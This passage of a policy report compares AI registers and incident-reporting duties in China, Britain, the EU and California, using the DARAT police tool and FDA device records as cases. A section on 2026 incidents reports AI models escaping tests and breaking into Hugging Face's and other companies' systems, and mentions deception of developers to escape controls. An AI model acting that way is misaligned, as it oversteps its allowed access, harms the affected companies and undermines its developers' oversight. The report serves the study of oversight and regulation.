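| China: generative AI filing | Not public | The company; the person responsible is named to officials only | Sent to officials only | Sent to officials only | Filing number shown with the product |
| Britain: transparency standard | Phase, such as development or full use | A senior official | Published | Some performance figures | None |
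| EU: high-risk database, from December 2027 | A reference for tracing the system, and whether it is still on sale | The provider | No field | Declaration of conformity, but no results | The tracing reference, if an incident report quotes it |
| California: frontier model law | A report for each new or substantially modified model | The developer | Summary, from large developers | Summary, from large developers | None |

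A dangerous answer is easiest to link to a filing in China, because the user can copy down the filing number. But the number doesn't show which version of the model gave the answer, and the developer may have updated the model many times since officials accepted the filing.

### A police entry from 2022

In October 2022, when the British standard was still voluntary, Hampshire Constabulary and Thames Valley Police registered DARAT, a tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse. Their entry, *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police*, is unusually detailed. It names the senior officer in charge, the outside data scientist who led the design and that scientist's company. It also describes the type of model and the years of police records used to build it.

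An investigator could also learn something about DARAT's accuracy. The developers tested DASH, the questionnaire officers were already using, and found it put only 46.83% of cases in the right risk category. An early version of DARAT was 20 percentage points more accurate but still put about a third of cases in the wrong category. The comparison probably overstates DARAT's advantage, because the developers judged both tools by definitions of risk they had written for DARAT.

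The 46 risks in the entry, which count delays in importing data twice, are ways the tool itself could fail, such as bias or missing data, not warning signs of abuse. Some are specific enough to matter in an inquiry. For example, the developers expected police to step in when DARAT flagged a case, which would change the outcome and so distort the data for training the next version. They had no solution yet, and wrote that they would need one before live use. If the forces had gone ahead without one, that statement would have been good evidence that they knew about the problem.

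The entry is much weaker on impact assessments. The police promised an algorithmic impact assessment and an equality impact assessment before implementation, and described their data protection assessment as ongoing. The fields for the description and date of these assessments contain only "N/A". *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency* (Zilka, Ashurst et al., 2023) raises the question of whether the British standard lets people assess whether police technology is lawful. To assess that for DARAT, a lawyer would want the impact assessments that are missing from the entry.

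The government's publication page for *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police* is dated 14 October 2022 and lists no later updates. Readers of the British register can sign up for emails about changes, but anyone following DARAT would apparently have received none. The register didn't show that the police had put the tool on hold. Pi and colleagues learned this from a 2025 report on police algorithms by Amnesty International, one of the register's few known users.

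The old DARAT entry could now mislead people. Hampshire County Council's *Risk management, MARAC and Daily MARAC* says Hampshire's police planned to adopt a different tool, called DARA, from April 2026. The National Police Chiefs' Council statement *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* describes DARA as the recommended tool for frontline officers making a first assessment. Someone looking into a Hampshire case from May 2026 could search the register for DARA, find DARAT and wrongly conclude that a machine-learning model had graded the case.

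The outdated entry has probably done little harm so far, since the forces seem to have stopped before using DARAT for real decisions. But nobody made the police correct it, and they would not have had to keep the record any more current for a tool in daily use.

### Who has used the filings?

Outsiders have mostly used filings to check whether an organisation kept a promise or followed a rule. In New York City, state auditors could find at least 17 potential problems at 32 companies because those companies had published something to examine. In California, the Midas Project used OpenAI's safety framework to argue in February 2026 that the company had released a model without the promised safeguards.

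OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the watchdog, the Midas Project, made a second allegation, that OpenAI had not done so for its latest models. Because the commitment was public, outsiders could check whether OpenAI had kept it, but it contained no information about how the models behave. If the allegation is right, the assessments that would have provided that information are not public.

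There seems to be no known court ruling that depended on an entry in an AI register. Courts can order companies and agencies to hand over internal documents, which are far more detailed than any of these entries. A register may therefore help a claimant mainly by showing which documents to ask for.

Journalists have a harder time when there is no entry. Liberty Investigates' *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* describes how reporters from WIRED and three partner organisations reconstructed the predictive software of Avon and Somerset Police from hundreds of pages of documents obtained through public records requests. The British register would have been little help. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request lists only two police records, one for DARAT and the other for a project in the West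 Midlands.

An entry might have saved the reporters some work. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* says one purpose of the records is to answer questions that people would otherwise raise through freedom of information requests. But a man named Pegram wanted to know how the police were using *his* data. The police refused to tell him, and did not confirm that he was on their app until he had hired solicitors. A register could not have answered his question, because it lists systems, not the people they score.

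### How medical devices connect the two records

American medical device regulation keeps separate but linkable records of products and accidents. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes the Food and Drug Administration's system as a possible model for AI. Health workers, patients and manufacturers report malfunctions and injuries to a database called MAUDE. Each report covers the product, what happened, the outcome for the patient and who is reporting. A second database lists each device's unique identifier, name, model and version.

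MAUDE reports also have a field for the device's clearance number. If a scanner overheats, an investigator can use that number to look up the clearance record and see what the manufacturer originally claimed. Other reports with the same identifier may show whether the fault is common.

This works less well for AI software. A hospital will notice when a scanner overheats, but if a program misses a small stroke, the doctor may miss it too, and then nobody will file a report. Even if somebody does, the report might name the product but not the version. The version is especially important when a developer is allowed to retrain the model under a plan agreed in advance, because two hospitals could be using the same product with different error rates.

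### Duties to report an incident

Most AI registers have no equivalent of MAUDE. Several newer laws do require companies to report incidents, but they define incidents differently.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Mostly events that cause death or injury, or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
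| EU: largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Two to 15 days under the Code of Practice | European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU: high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights duties | 15 days at most, and less for deaths | National market surveillance authorities |
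| China: 2023 generative AI rules | Illegal content that a provider discovers | No fixed number of days | The relevant authorities |

In China, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain or otherwise improve the model, and report the content to the authorities. This focus on illegal content fits the political emphasis of China's filing system. The CAC's public notices list completed filings but don't mention reports of illegal content, so outsiders can't compare a model's filing with its later failures.

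Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. CalMatters (2025) gives the reporting deadlines.

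A report must cover the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved a frontier model, but it doesn't have to give the model's version or refer to the safety report that the developer published at release. A developer that learns more after sending its first report may amend it but does not have to, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. The Office of Emergency Services must review what developers send, but first accounts of accidents are often incomplete, and developers could leave them uncorrected.

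The public has not seen any of these reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on the incidents, but according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), that report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Readers therefore won't be able to match an incident to a company's safety framework and check whether the company had foreseen it.

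Before the law took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised it for lacking a systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Incident reporting has a similar problem, because an official who receives no report cannot tell whether nothing happened or a company failed to report it.

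### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, Anthropic described four similar events in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and Meta and Google confirmed to news organisations that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

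These incidents were an early test of SB 53, which had been in force for about seven months. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to the same Mission Local article, the details came from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

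The law's drafters anticipated this kind of event. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that the list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks and loss of control, but only on a scale of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control on a smaller scale counts only if it kills or injures someone. A break-in that injures nobody therefore falls below the threshold, even though it may be the best available warning of a worse one.

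European rules are broader on this point. The Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code. If any of them sent the Commission a report about these incidents, neither the company nor the Commission appears to have published it.

Filings made at release also can't help investigate an accident in testing if the model is unreleased, because no transparency report exists yet. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* sets out California's closest equivalent, a required confidential summary of risks from internal use. These summaries cover a company's assessments of what might happen, so a complete one could leave out an accident that had occurred.

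The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had to ask the companies directly. CBS News reported in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. California can share its incident reports with the federal government, but OpenAI did not have to write one about Hugging Face, so the state may have had nothing to share.

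Investigators would still have needed subpoenas even with a good filing, because they want emails, logs and test plans that no register collects. The companies' published safety frameworks might still help the FTC. If a company told the public that it isolates its models during dangerous tests, officials can compare that statement with what its engineers did.

No known filing supplied the facts about these incidents. Most of what the public knows comes from companies that chose to disclose it, so a similar incident at a less open company could still be secret. The laws may have indirectly encouraged some of these disclosures, since a company that expects stricter rules has reason to look candid, but there is no direct evidence of this.

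The incidents did create pressure to strengthen the rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies had until 16 November to deliver recommendations, including on expanded incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 November, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

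Ziosi and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that California must ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They also ask how officials should triage that information. A lower reporting threshold would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but it would also bring in many minor faults, and the office would need people who can tell which reports matter.

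### Connecting registers to incident reports

McKernon and colleagues propose that governments keep a register of frontier models and suggest that it could be closely linked to mandatory incident reports. Officials who received a report could then look up the model involved, its developer, its training and the results of its safety tests. Pi and colleagues think the British register could gain from a similar link, because regulators could trace a harm to a particular system and intervene more precisely.

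The link could also work in the other direction. If five hospitals reported the same kind of error and officials traced all five reports to products built on one model, they could warn everyone else using that model. Without a common identifier, the five reports might look like unrelated faults in five products.

The first difficulty is secrecy. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a register could expose commercially valuable details, such as a model's design and the sources of its training data, and that some of this information could help people build dangerous models. They want the register to be "pragmatically confidential and secure". A confidential register would help government investigators but exclude journalists, researchers and the people a system has harmed, who supplied or uncovered much of what is known about the cases above.

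The link needs very little sensitive information, though. A government could publish each model's identifier, its developer, the dates of each version and the number of incidents, and keep the technical details for officials. Companies would still object to a public count of incidents, partly because the most honest company might appear the most dangerous. Anthropic's four disclosed cases could already give that impression.

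Keeping the entries current would be harder. McKernon and colleagues recommend that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Suppose a developer updates its model every month and corrects the entry every six months, just after an update. If an incident happened at a random time, there would be a one-in-six chance that the entry described the version in use, because each correction would be accurate for only a month.

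Their measures to reduce paperwork could make this worse. Developers could group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable ones. An incident might then involve a smaller model whose entry contains little about its safeguards. More frequent updates would help, but McKernon and colleagues warn that excessive reporting could burden companies and officials, slow development, or deter companies from complying.

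A developer could avoid much of this work by automatically giving each version a unique identifier and recording it in the system's logs. Incident reports would include the identifier, and the register would keep the safety information that was current at the time. The developer would then need to write a new description only when something important had changed. Under most present rules, the developer would still largely decide which changes are important.

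McKernon and colleagues also argue that a register needs penalties to stay accurate. They suggest fines based on a company's turnover and a duty for business customers to check that a model is registered. A customer such as a hospital could easily see whether a model is listed, but would find it harder to tell whether its description is out of date.

Twice-yearly confirmation would suit slow-moving public systems better than frontier models. It would have required the police to review their DARAT entry again by April 2023 and every six months after that. Incident reports alone would not have prompted a correction, because a tool the police have put on hold is unlikely to cause an incident.
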